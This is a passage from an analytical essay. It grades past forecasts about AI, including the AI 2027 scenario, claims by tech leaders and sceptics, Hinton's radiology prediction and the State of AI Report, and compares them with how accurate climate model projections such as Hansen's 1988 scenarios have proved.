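The takeoff would begin in 2035 if AI is progressing at 17% of the predicted pace, but in autumn 2027, roughly nine months late, if it is progressing at about the predicted rate from a lower start. Second Thoughts accepted the clarification and corrected its article. Kokotajlo's explanation seems right about the rate, but his team did misjudge the starting point of a central quantity that nobody can measure well. In a later METR study, AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR considered this an underestimate because people who expected AI to help were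 less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that AI made their coding about four times faster.

### The August 2026 regrade

The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the grade to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures are included and how they are averaged, and used 75% as its central figure. At that pace, an *automated coder* would arrive in mid-2027. An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it.

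Some of the improvement is real, because revenue and valuations had grown quickly. By spring, Lifland considered valuations about on trend and revenue ahead of it. *AI 2027* has the leading company earning $55 billion a year by the end of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion a year by July, so at least one was earning $50 billion or more.

But the project also stopped grading the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the bad miss on SWE-bench, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had mostly done well. Removing them is defensible because older predictions are less informative about current progress. But the 65% and the 75% are based on different sets of predictions, so the ten-point rise doesn't show how much progress sped up. In November the project went further and judged that AI-driven acceleration was now ahead of the scenario.

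The August list was most wrong about public concern, which hardly rose in the survey the writers had chosen. They suggested that the survey might be a poor measure, because AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. One reader replied that he trusted the survey more than the impressions of people who spend their time around others interested in AI. The project agreed that outsiders with no other evidence should do the same.

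Political events also departed from the story. In its mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority. As far as the writers knew in August, this hadn't happened. AI 2027 was more accurate on technology, putting the best Chinese models about six months behind the American ones. An outside index suggested four months, and the writers suspect the true gap is larger.

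### Do these grades deserve trust?

The writers graded themselves, but they published a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction and its result, so outsiders can recalculate the total. They are more lenient with descriptions than with numbers, and judged most of the descriptions to be on pace. One passage describes AI companies writing documents that set out how their models should behave. Companies were already doing this when *AI 2027* came out, and the writers admit that it was an easy prediction.

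Readers found other weak grades. *AI 2027* predicts that companies will update their models "frequently", which could mean every day or every few months. The project cited higher risk ratings from OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence for the scenario's prediction that AI could help terrorists design biological weapons. A reader pointed out that Anthropic had only said it couldn't rule out the need for stronger safeguards, and that OpenAI had only said it expected *future* models to reach the higher level. These ratings are precautions, so they are weak evidence that AI can already do what the scenario describes.

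It is also unclear whether 65% is a bad result. Lifland told Filan that 2027 had been close to Kokotajlo's median only when they began writing. At publication the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, and moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. In a comment on the sceptical essay *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a member of the team said they had put the scenario at roughly the 80th percentile for speed, which means they saw about an 80% chance of slower progress.

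This is a good reply to anyone who treats a missed date as a failed forecast, but the project's own presentation encouraged that reading. According to the summary that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the scenario "represents our best guess about what that might look like". Someone reading that sentence would be unlikely to guess that one of the scenario's writers saw an 80% chance of slower progress than it describes.

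### What the first two years can't show

A reader of Second Thoughts complained that *AI 2027* is two stories, one in which AI improves fairly normally until early 2027, and another in which it suddenly takes over most office work. Accuracy about the first story is weak evidence for the second, because someone who expects no takeoff could have predicted much the same benchmark scores and revenue for 2025.

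At the end of 2025, AI was on the corrected time-horizon curve, with an 80% horizon below an hour and a half. But the curve then rises to about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026, which requires more than six doublings in a year, or one in under two months. METR's best 80% figure in early May was about three hours, and even GPT-6 Astra's *50%* horizon was only about one working week in September. The prediction for the end of 2026 therefore looks too high.

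Kokotajlo partly accepts the objection. He told Collier that people judging *AI 2027* should give some weight to the success of his 2021 scenario, but should not rely on it alone. The 2021 scenario covers the steps from models that predict text to chatbots, reasoning and agents. *AI 2027* adds large organisations of AI agents, continual learning, new kinds of AI system and research that speeds itself up, so it could be wrong in more ways.

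Lifland expects useful evidence before the takeoff, though he worries that it will be ambiguous enough for people to ignore. The speed-up of AI research is probably the best indicator, since the takeoff depends on it directly, but it is also one of the hardest things to measure. In February the project guessed that even by the end of 2026 nobody could be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

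Sceptics have made predictions that will help in judging the scenario. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2027 AI will not outperform most programmers or AI researchers, and will not substantially speed up software projects. It also rejects the claim in *AI 2027* that by July 2027 AI will make games of 2025 quality in a month. One member of the *AI 2027* team commented on the essay and agreed with most of its predictions as a description of the median case, so some of them could come true without contradicting that person's views.

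## Have company leaders and sceptics been right about code, jobs and the economy?

Kokotajlo's scenarios are many pages long, but most famous predictions about AI are a sentence or two from an interview. The grades for these short predictions depend heavily on the exact wording and the deadline. The table lists five claims by people who expected fast change and five by well-known sceptics.

| Forecaster | Claim | Deadline | Grade |
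|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI is smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman | AI agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | Missed on most readings |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | It builds an automated research intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measure |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning does better than radiologists | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Wrong about the job, partly right about reading scans |
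| Gary Marcus, 2025 | No AI system solves more than four of a set of hard tasks | End of 2025 | Right |
| Gary Marcus, on a July 2025 forecast | World-class AI mathematicians within a year are "pure fantasy" | July 2026 | Probably wrong |
| Rodney Brooks, 2018 | A "next big thing" beyond deep learning emerges | 2023 to 2027 | Right about the date, doubtful about "beyond" |
| Rodney Brooks, 2018 | Talking assistants that keep long-term context are in use | 2025 | Missed, too optimistic |
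| Yann LeCun | Human-level AI is about a decade away | 2030s | Open |

These are famous claims rather than a random sample, which probably makes the optimists look worse. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor graded a dozen predictions about that year and found nine too optimistic. She points out that people who make notable short-range predictions tend to think AI is about to become impressive.

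### What the company leaders promised

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said on 10 March 2025 that he expected AI to be writing 90% of the code in "three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it writes essentially all of it. *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025), published that week, dropped the "may" in a photo caption, and Fortune (2026) later gave the deadline as six to nine months.

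He didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant everyone's, he was far off, because in January 2026, four months after the deadline, Fortune put AI's share of code at about 20% to 40% in most businesses. He may have meant only Anthropic's code, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* doubted that claim too, seven months after he made it. By January, Anthropic was saying that its AI, Claude, had written almost all of a new product, Claude Cowork. The prediction therefore came true late, and it clearly did so for only one product at one company.

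Even if the 90% figure had been correct, it would have meant less than it seemed to. Taylor doesn't think the number of lines of code is a relevant measure, and Amodei himself said that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure.

Musk's claim is hard to grade because he didn't define "smarter". Taylor calls it mostly false, with the caveat that AI is very good at some things and poor at others. Musk had qualified that claim with "probably", but in 2025 he made a more confident one. He predicted an AI "smarter than any human at anything" that year or, if not, "next year for sure", meaning by the end of 2026.

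Altman's prediction about agents is vaguer still, since one agent doing useful work at one company could count as joining the workforce. AI Forecast Ledger marks it as missed. Data from Altman's own company, OpenAI, suggest that this is fair, because if agents joined its workforce, they did so in 2026. OpenAI says its typical researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of that year. Until June, all the agents together ran for fewer hours than the research staff worked, but by mid-August they were running for 3.1 workdays per human workday.

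eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* warns against reading the 3.1 as a number of replaced researchers, because it only shows how much work OpenAI hands over. The same caution applies to the research intern, the one leaders' goal in the table that someone has declared met. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An intern with that record would need close supervision, though many human interns do too. The goal was a target the company could work towards and then grade itself, so meeting it is weaker evidence of foresight than a correct prediction about the wider world.

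Three of the four company leaders' claims in the table were misses. This is consistent with Todd's finding that leaders' forecasts were only slightly too early, since a claim can clearly miss its deadline and still come true within a year. His rule that "six months" means six to 18 months fits Anthropic's own code well, but probably doesn't fit everyone else's. Amodei has defended his longer record in a similar way. He told Patel, a podcast host, that AI had improved about as he expected, give or take a year or two, although he might not have predicted its particular strength in code. An error of a year or two is small in a ten-year forecast, but it is several times longer than the window he gave in March 2025.

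### What the sceptics said

Marcus' best forecast was that no single system would solve more than four of the Marcus-Brundage tasks by the end of 2025. These are difficult tests named after him and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. Taylor thinks AI could perhaps pass one of them, on reading comprehension. Marcus counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct.

That is a good record, but it is often easy to predict correctly that some hard thing will not happen within a year. Finley's critic did very well by always forecasting "no tornado". We can't tell how much of the score is skill without another forecaster's answers to the same 17 questions.

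Marcus did worse when he judged progress in mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said that AI "world-class mathematicians" were likely to emerge within a year. Marcus called this "pure fantasy", according to Todd. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 holds up, Schmidt's forecast missed by only about two months on a strict reading, and Marcus was wrong to call it a fantasy. Many others also doubted that progress would be so fast. Even Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%.

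Another of his claims can't be graded because he gave no date or measure that would settle what he meant. In an interview with Hoffmann, *'Not on the Best Path'*, Marcus argued that large language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns". If he meant that progress would soon slow, METR's measurements since then go against him. But if he meant that each improvement costs more than the last, he could be right even while progress speeds up, because companies have been spending much more.

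AI Forecast Ledger includes a forecast by LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, that human-level AI is about a decade away. The forecast is still pending. People call him a sceptic because he disagrees with the company leaders, but his date is earlier than the median dates from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and AI Impacts' latest survey.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has the most useful record of the three, because he published dozens of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that they held up well but were slightly too optimistic overall, although many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. He predicted that no lab would demonstrate a robot that could carry a parcel from a van into a house before 2025, and nobody has demonstrated one yet. He also expected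 talking assistants with long-term context to be in use by 2025. ChatGPT can hold a spoken conversation, but Brooks thinks it still lacks long-term memory.

Brooks's scoring system favours him, though. Most of his predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, and such a prediction can fail only if it happens sooner. In mid-2026 he closed seven predictions ahead of time in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. Six were of this kind, and he counted them all as correct. They included a prediction that robots able to help elderly people wash and get out of bed would come no earlier than 2028, even though Brooks says he was far too optimistic about this. The seventh, that there would be more than weekly suborbital tourist flights by 2026, was the only one with a deadline, and it failed.

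Two of Brooks's other grades depend on generous readings. He predicted that a next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models, which became famous in that period. But large language models are a form of deep learning, so a strict grader would credit him only with the date. He also predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032. Waymo, Google's sister company, already runs a very similar service in several cities. Brooks doesn't regard Waymo's cars as truly driverless, because remote staff can send them instructions. However, he agreed to count Waymo-style services for a different prediction, that 50 big cities wouldn't have them before 2028. If he applied that looser standard to both, the 2032 prediction would probably have failed already.

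The sceptics were more accurate than the optimists about what would happen by the end of 2025 and about robots, but not about what AI would be able to do in mathematics.

### An investor's audit of 69 forecasts

The *State of AI Report* gives a larger sample than any of these individuals. By October 2026 it had graded 69 forecasts made since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48% if only full hits count, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Its publisher, Benaich, invests in AI companies, and its writers grade their own forecasts, but they publish a reason for every verdict.

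The report explains its misses as errors of timing more often than of direction. In 2018 it predicted that access to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China within a year. It graded this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Other misses were errors of direction. The report expected investment in humanoid robots to fade because the robots had no market yet, but investors kept funding them.

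An analysis of the forecasts made up to 2024 also breaks the results down by topic. (The topics add up to 57 forecasts, although the report says it had graded 59.)

| Topic | Forecasts graded | Score, with half credit for partial hits |
|---|---|---|
| Industry (products, adoption, company behaviour) | 10 | 75% |
| Policy | 6 | 67% |
| Research | 16 | 63% |
| Hardware | 8 | 44% |
| Geopolitics | 4 | 38% |
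| Investment | 4 | 38% |

The report scored lowest on investment, even though an investor wrote it, but four forecasts are too few to prove anything. It did somewhat better on industry adoption than on research, which would be surprising if effects were always harder to predict than capabilities. However, its industry forecasts were mostly about what particular companies would do within twelve months, and predicting that a company will release a product is different from predicting how the product will affect an occupation.

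### Why are there more radiologists than in 2016?

Hinton's forecast is the best case for studying that difference, because ten years have passed since he made it. In 2016 Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a Toronto audience that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. The fuller quotation in Inside Story continues, "It might be ten years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

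The advice was bad. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, the number of active radiologists in the US has grown by about 10% in ten years, and there is a severe shortage. Employers had 7,469 open positions in May 2026, and average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. AI Forecast Ledger cites a 17.3% rise in the number of radiologists between 2014 and 2023. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016. Since a radiology residency often takes five or six years, hospitals that had stopped training people in 2016 would have had almost no new specialists since about 2022.

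Gans, an economist who was in the audience, separates Hinton's advice from the forecast behind it, which was about a task. Hinton has since said that he meant only image analysis, and he did better on that narrower claim. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detects pneumonia more accurately than a panel of certified radiologists. But most such models look for one condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover a day's work. AI can therefore beat experts on a sound benchmark that covers only a small part of the task.

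Reading images is also only about a third of a radiologist's working time, according to Mousa's research as Gans summarises it. The rest goes on supervising scans, talking to other doctors and teaching. If AI makes a share $f$ of someone's work $s$ times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, their total output rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

With $f$ at one third, an AI that doubled reading speed would raise a radiologist's output by 20%. Even an AI that read every image instantly and perfectly would raise it by only 50%.

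Hospitals would then need fewer radiologists only if the amount of work grew by less than that. The work has been growing fast, partly because patients are older and partly because AI tools have made scans quicker and cheaper. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Something similar happened to accountants in the 1990s, when spreadsheets took over their routine calculations and they moved into advisory work.

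Rules and liability also slow the adoption of AI in radiology. Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Developers need new approval when they retrain a model, and insurers are wary of covering automated diagnosis because one fault could harm many patients at once. Some people think these rules are now the main obstacle. The head of New York's public hospitals has said that AI could replace a great many radiologists immediately. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* rejects this view as unsafe.

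About half of American radiologists now use AI in some way. But Issue Number One (2026), a site run by New York journalism students, found in May that AI wasn't yet doing enough to relieve their workloads, because new algorithms need so much supervision and checking. One interviewee compared this with early self-driving cars, which needed twice as many people as ordinary cars.

The survival of radiologists is less reassuring for other workers than Gans argues. He reasons that radiologists' work seemed unusually exposed to AI, but few office jobs have a law that requires a licensed person to do the final step, and few have demand that rises as the population ages.

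### Delayed effects or an ordinary technology?

The wider economy looks much like radiology so far. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI had not had large effects on GDP or employment. He counts this as a success for most forecasters, himself included, because they hadn't expected large effects by then. Some companies, including Snap and Block, have said that AI was a reason for laying off thousands of people. This is weak evidence that AI caused the layoffs, since a company may prefer to credit new technology rather than admit that it hired too many people.

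Use of AI has nonetheless grown faster than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected AI to assist with about 18% of working hours by 2030. If that is the same measure as the 5.7% of tasks at the end of 2025, use needs to grow by only about 26% a year to reach 18%. AI's share of code in most businesses rose from almost nothing to between 20% and 40% in three years.

The commentator Hanania writes that people who predicted AI would improve quickly have been right, which makes the missing growth and job losses harder to explain. The formula above explains part of this. At OpenAI, for example, the median researcher now uses more than $600 of AI a day, but the company doesn't expect its research to speed up by as much as its figures for code and experiments, because the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of people's time. Agents' short horizons on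 real work, which Naam calculated from company data, explain another part.

Some economists and forecasters interpret this evidence as a sign that the effects are only delayed. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would make programmers more productive while parts of the job still needed a person, but that it would eventually take over those parts too. The change could then be sudden, because most of the effect in the formula comes at the very end. Output per person doubles when AI does half of a job instantly, rises tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%.

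The other reading is that AI is an ordinary technology, like electricity, that firms will take a long time to absorb. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect transformative effects to come "on the timescale of decades", as quoted by Taylor. Brooks, who takes a similar view, thinks people go wrong by assuming that research, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change all move at the same speed.

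Both of these readings predict today's quiet labour market, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. If AI's effects took 30 years to appear, it would be indistinguishable from an ordinary technology, so anyone who says the effects are lagging should say by how much.

Software is a better test than radiology, since no law requires a human to write the final version. One measure is how long other businesses take to match Anthropic's share of AI-written code. If they need two or three years, the lag is short. If they catch up but finish no more software per employee, writing code was not the bottleneck, which would favour the ordinary-technology reading. A second measure is how often people have to step in. At OpenAI they did so in more than half of the successful longer tasks. If that share fell towards zero on tasks of the same difficulty, AI would be taking over the last parts of the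 job, as Amodei expects, and employment should then fall in occupations where AI can do nearly everything. If people instead move to new tasks and employers keep hiring, as happened with accountants, the delay doesn't explain why employment hasn't fallen.

Forecasts with deadlines will also help show which reading is correct. Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, although Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that he has since put more weight on jobs changing and expanding. Guive Assadi, in Taylor's collection, gives less than a 30% chance that American unemployment will stay above 10% for any six months in the same period. Normal unemployment in 2030 would count against Amodei's warning, but it would support the ordinary-technology reading only if AI had by then become able to do most of the work in question. The forecaster Matthew Barnett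 expects *AI 2027* to look roughly correct until about 2029, but he expects no year of US economic growth above 15% before 2030. If he is right, growth figures alone will be little help this decade in judging which reading is correct.

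## How accurate have climate projections been, and why?

An AI forecaster can be wrong about how much money and computing power companies will use, about what AI will be able to do as a result, or both. Climate scientists have a similar problem, since warming depends on emissions they can't predict. They usually publish *conditional projections*, which are estimates of how much warming will follow if greenhouse gases rise by a given amount. Some of these projections are more than fifty years old, so we can now check the assumed rise in greenhouse gases separately from the estimate of the warming it would cause.

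### Two tests of 17 projections

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) tested 17 projections of the Earth's average surface temperature, published between 1970 and 2001. They compared each one with observed temperatures up to 2017 or the year the projection ended. They left an eighteenth, from 2007, out of the main analysis because there were too few years of observations to compare it with.

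Their first test compares the projected rate of warming with the observed rate. Their second test compares warming per unit of *forcing*, the energy imbalance that greenhouse gases and other drivers impose on the planet, in watts per square metre:

$$\text{Implied response} = 3.7 \times \frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}$$

Here $\Delta T$ is the change in temperature, $\Delta F$ is the change in forcing, and 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide (CO₂). If temperature rises by 0.2°C while forcing rises by 0.4, the implied warming is 1.85°C per doubling. A model can pass this test even if its makers assumed the wrong emissions.

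A projection counts as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them includes zero. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent on the first test, while four projected too much warming and three too little. Fourteen were consistent on the second test.

Hausfather and colleagues also calculated skill scores, in which 1 is a perfect match and anything below 0 is worse than predicting no change. The score is roughly 1 minus the projection's error as a share of the actual trend, so a projection whose warming rate is 54% too high scores about 0.46. The table gives some of the scores, with uncertainty ranges in brackets.

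| Projection | Warming over time | Warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 (0.69 to 0.99) | 0.41 (−0.26 to 0.90) |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 (0.16 to 0.25) | 0.42 (0.28 to 0.59) |
| Sawyer, 1972 | 0.83 (0.49 to 0.99) | 0.83 (0.43 to 0.98) |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 (0.08 to 0.77) | 0.79 (0.41 to 0.98) |
| First report of the UN's climate panel (IPCC), 1990 | 0.63 (0.29 to 0.87) | 0.86 (0.68 to 0.99) |
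| Third IPCC report, 2001 | 0.81 (0.15 to 0.98) | 0.76 (−0.13 to 0.98) |
| Average of all projections | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The average score is the same in both columns, even though more projections passed the second test. Of the 17 scores, eight rose, eight fell and one stayed the same. All five projections that failed the first test and passed the second got better scores. But a 1970 projection by Syukuro Manabe fell from 0.84 to 0.51 and still passed, because its range was so wide. Fourteen passes out of 17 is therefore a good result, but on a somewhat lenient test.

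Mitchell's projection shows why the second test is useful. Several models from the 1970s did not account for the time the oceans take to absorb heat, so they projected too much warming for a given forcing. They also left out every greenhouse gas except CO₂, so their forcing was too low. The two errors roughly cancelled, and Mitchell got the temperature almost right with a model that was much too sensitive.

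"No change" was a harder baseline to beat for climate than it would have been for AI benchmarks. In 1970 scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades, so extending the trend would have done even worse than predicting no change. The early modellers predicted a reversal that wasn't yet visible in the data. Sawyer expected 0.6°C of warming by 2000, and the actual figure was about 0.5°C. Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?*, calls Sawyer's accuracy somewhat fortuitous. Schmidt is a NASA climate modeller and one of Hausfather's co-authors, so the evaluators were not outsiders, though they published their data and code.

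### Hansen's 1988 projection

The best-known of the 17 projections come from James Hansen, a NASA scientist who presented them to the US Senate in June 1988. He ran one model under three scenarios. Forcing grew exponentially in A, grew roughly linearly in B, and stayed almost constant after 2000 in C. Hansen called B the most plausible.

The temperature trends in the table come from three successive checks: *Hansen's 1988 projections* (2007), from RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists; Gavin Schmidt's *30 years after Hansen's testimony* (2018); and RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, updated in January 2026.

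| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in forcing, compared with the best estimate of what happened | 97% too fast | 27% too fast | About 40% too slow | – |
| Warming per decade, 1984–2006 | 0.39°C | 0.24°C | 0.24°C | 0.21–0.24°C |
| Warming per decade, 1984–2017 | 0.33°C | 0.28°C | 0.16°C | 0.19–0.21°C |
| Warming per decade, 1984–2025 | 0.35°C | 0.29°C | 0.15°C | 0.23°C |

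Scenario B warmed 54% too fast between 1988 and 2017. Because its forcing also grew 27% too fast, we can split the error into two parts:

$$1.54 \approx 1.27 \times 1.21$$

The factor of 1.27 is Hansen's error about greenhouse gases, and the factor of 1.21 is the model's error about how much warming they cause. On this multiplicative scale, the greenhouse gas error accounts for slightly more than half of the total. The model's error is small enough to be consistent with observations, so Scenario B passed the second test despite failing the first.

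Hansen's assumptions about CO₂ were good, but he overestimated methane, nitrous oxide and, above all, the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. His team designed the scenarios in 1983, before governments agreed to restrict CFCs in the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that a climate model could not have predicted.

Gavin Schmidt estimated that with the correct forcing the model would have warmed by 0.20–0.22°C per decade, by cutting its trend by 20–30%. But if the forcing was 20–30% too high, the trend should be divided by 1.2 to 1.3, which gives 0.22–0.23°C per decade, slightly above the measured rate as of 2017. The model was probably somewhat too sensitive. It warmed by 4.2°C in the long run when CO₂ doubled, and Schmidt thinks 3.6°C would have fitted better.

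The economist Ross McKitrick and the atmospheric scientist John Christy reject this kind of correction in *The Hansen forecasts 30 years later* (2018). They argue that turning gas levels into forcing is part of the model, so a reviewer shouldn't adjust the forcing afterwards. They found that Scenario C matched the observed trend best, although it assumed that greenhouse gases stopped rising in 2000. They suggested that greenhouse gases might have had very little effect since the 1990s.

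McKitrick and Christy have a point about what a model should be judged on. But most of Scenario B's excess forcing came from the wrong amounts of gas, which they acknowledge for methane and CFCs. Scenario C also matched observations for the wrong reason, because it combined too little forcing with too sensitive a model. The years since 2017 are strong evidence against McKitrick and Christy's suggestion. If greenhouse gases had stopped mattering, the observed trend should have stayed near Scenario C's, but it rose to 0.23°C per decade and is now closer to Scenario B's.

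Some critics judged Hansen's projections by a scenario whose assumptions had not come true. According to Schmidt, Pat Michaels told Congress that Hansen's predictions were wrong by 300%, using a graph from which he had erased Scenarios B and C. Twenty years later, Michaels and Ryan Maue wrote in the Wall Street Journal (2018) that Scenario C had matched observed temperatures best.

RealClimate judged Scenario B too favourably in 2007, when it estimated that the scenario's forcing was only 5–10% too high and called its warming an excellent match to observations. Scenario C had warmed just as fast as B by then, despite its much lower forcing, because natural variation hid the difference. It took about another decade to tell the scenarios apart.

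### The record warmth of 2023 to 2025

Temperatures set a record in 2023 and again in 2024, which was 1.47°C warmer than the 1850–1900 average. Many people then asked whether the models had projected too little warming. Hausfather compared three generations of models with observations up to October 2025 in Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* (2025). The generations, CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6, are named after the international project that coordinates them.

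| Models | Run in about | Warming since 1970 | Warming since the early 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP3 | 2004 | About right | Too slow |
| CMIP5 | 2011 | About 10% too fast | Too slow |
| CMIP6 | 2020 | About 25% too fast | About right |
| CMIP6 without the most sensitive models | 2020 | Slightly too fast | Observations within the models' range |

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. It can be used to identify plausible models, but its fit since 1970 isn't a successful forecast, because researchers chose which models to keep partly based on past observations.

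The world warmed by about 0.4°C per decade over the last 15 years of the comparison, twice the long-term rate. Hausfather thinks natural variation probably explains part of this, because the period began with a cool La Niña and ended soon after a warm El Niño. He puts the human-caused rate closer to 0.3°C. By contrast, models seemed to project too much warming between 1998 and 2012, when warming appeared to slow. That gap largely disappeared once natural variation reversed and scientists corrected for a change in how ships and buoys measured sea temperature.

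*How robust is our accelerometer?* (Lenssen, 2026) discusses an analysis by Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf, who removed the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun from the temperature record and found that warming had sped up significantly. The raw temperatures show no detectable acceleration. Warming also speeds up in the CMIP6 models that remain after excluding the most sensitive ones, from 0.18°C per decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30°C in 2013–2025, and the observed temperatures are within their range. However, the models' assumptions about pollution differ from what happened. Cleaner shipping fuel and cleaner Chinese air removed particles that had been reflecting sunlight, so part of any error may again come from the assumed forcing.

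Within days, news reports were saying that Foster and Rahmstorf had predicted warming of 1.5°C by 2030, without mentioning that the projection was conditional. Foster replied in a comment that they had only said this would happen if warming continued at the pace of the last decade.

Scientists still disagree about how fast the planet will warm over the next few decades. Skeptical Science's *The great acceleration debate* gives the IPCC's projected rate as about 0.24°C per decade and Hansen's as 0.32°C. In *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year*, Hansen argues from satellite measurements of reflected sunlight that doubling CO₂ will eventually cause at least 4°C of warming. If he is right, most current projections are too low even if their emissions assumptions are correct.

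### Where climate models do worse

Global average temperature is one of the easiest things for climate models to get right. *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (Simpson, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) reviews 27 features of the climate and rates the models' results as successes for ten, partial successes for seven, failures for six and uncertain for four. These models used estimates of the actual forcing, so wrong emissions scenarios can't explain most of the failures.

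Most models projected that the eastern tropical Pacific would warm faster than the western part, but the opposite happened. Only one of 495 simulations had a difference in warming as large as the best estimate of the real one. Models also projected that the air in dry regions would become more humid, but it hasn't, and they underestimated the rise in extreme summer heat in western and central Europe. They correctly projected the loss of Arctic sea ice, but in one generation of models, only the simulations with too much global warming lost ice as fast as the Arctic did. RealClimate (2025) finds that sea-ice projections have since improved gradually, through many small changes.

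Regional climate depends on winds and currents, which can move heat from one place to another without changing the total, so they affect the global average much less. Similarly, the AI researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted the overall pace of progress better than progress on particular tasks.

Simpson and colleagues warn that failures are easier to publish than successes, and some apparent failures came from faulty observations. For example, earlier studies found more winter cold extremes than models predicted, but the mismatch disappeared after researchers accounted for changes in where measurements were available.

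Forecasts of climate technology have not shared this accuracy, because they depend on what people decide to build. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament, for example, were too optimistic about cheap hydrogen.

### What AI forecasters don't have

Climate modellers knew from physics how greenhouse gases trap heat before they could see much warming, so they could predict a change of direction. AI researchers know that systems improve regularly with more computation and data, but they have no accepted theory of which abilities will appear at which level. METR's time-horizon trend describes past results without explaining why horizons double at a particular rate or when the doubling might stop. In this respect it is more like von Foerster's population curve than a climate model.

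Global temperature also changes slowly, so Scenario B had overshot by only about 0.3°C after 30 years, even though its trend was far too high. By contrast, if a forecaster expects AI's time horizon to double every 207 days and it doubles every 110, the forecast is too low by a factor of about 25 after three years. But AI forecasters can discover their errors sooner, whereas it took about three decades to distinguish Hansen's scenarios.

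Hausfather and colleagues could check projections against five temperature records that broadly agree. In AI, METR's time horizon, benchmark scores and success on real work give very different impressions of progress. Even when people agree on a threshold, modest differences in the rate of change can shift the date it is reached by years. The average CMIP6 model reached 1.5°C in about 2025 and the average CMIP5 model in about 2030, although they differ only modestly in how fast they warm. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have the same problem, and people also dispute what would count as AGI.

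Inputs are also harder to separate from results in AI than in climate. Warming doesn't cause people to emit much more CO₂ within a few decades, so climate modellers can treat emissions as given. But better AI brings in revenue that pays for more computing power, and it may speed up AI research directly.

### The same two tests for AI

A two-part test is still possible if forecasters publish two things: how much spending and computation they expect each year, and how capable they expect AI to be at each level of computation, whatever the date. Graders could then use

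$$\frac{\text{horizon doublings}}{\text{year}} = \frac{\text{computation doublings}}{\text{year}} \times \frac{\text{horizon doublings}}{\text{computation doubling}}$$

Suppose a forecaster makes the predictions in this invented example.

| | Forecast | Outcome | Outcome divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings of computation per year | 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Doublings of time horizon per doubling of computation | 0.75 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
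| Doublings of time horizon per year | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |

The last row shows only that AI progressed twice as fast as predicted. The first two rows show that the forecaster mostly misjudged what computation would achieve, so correcting the spending forecast wouldn't help much.

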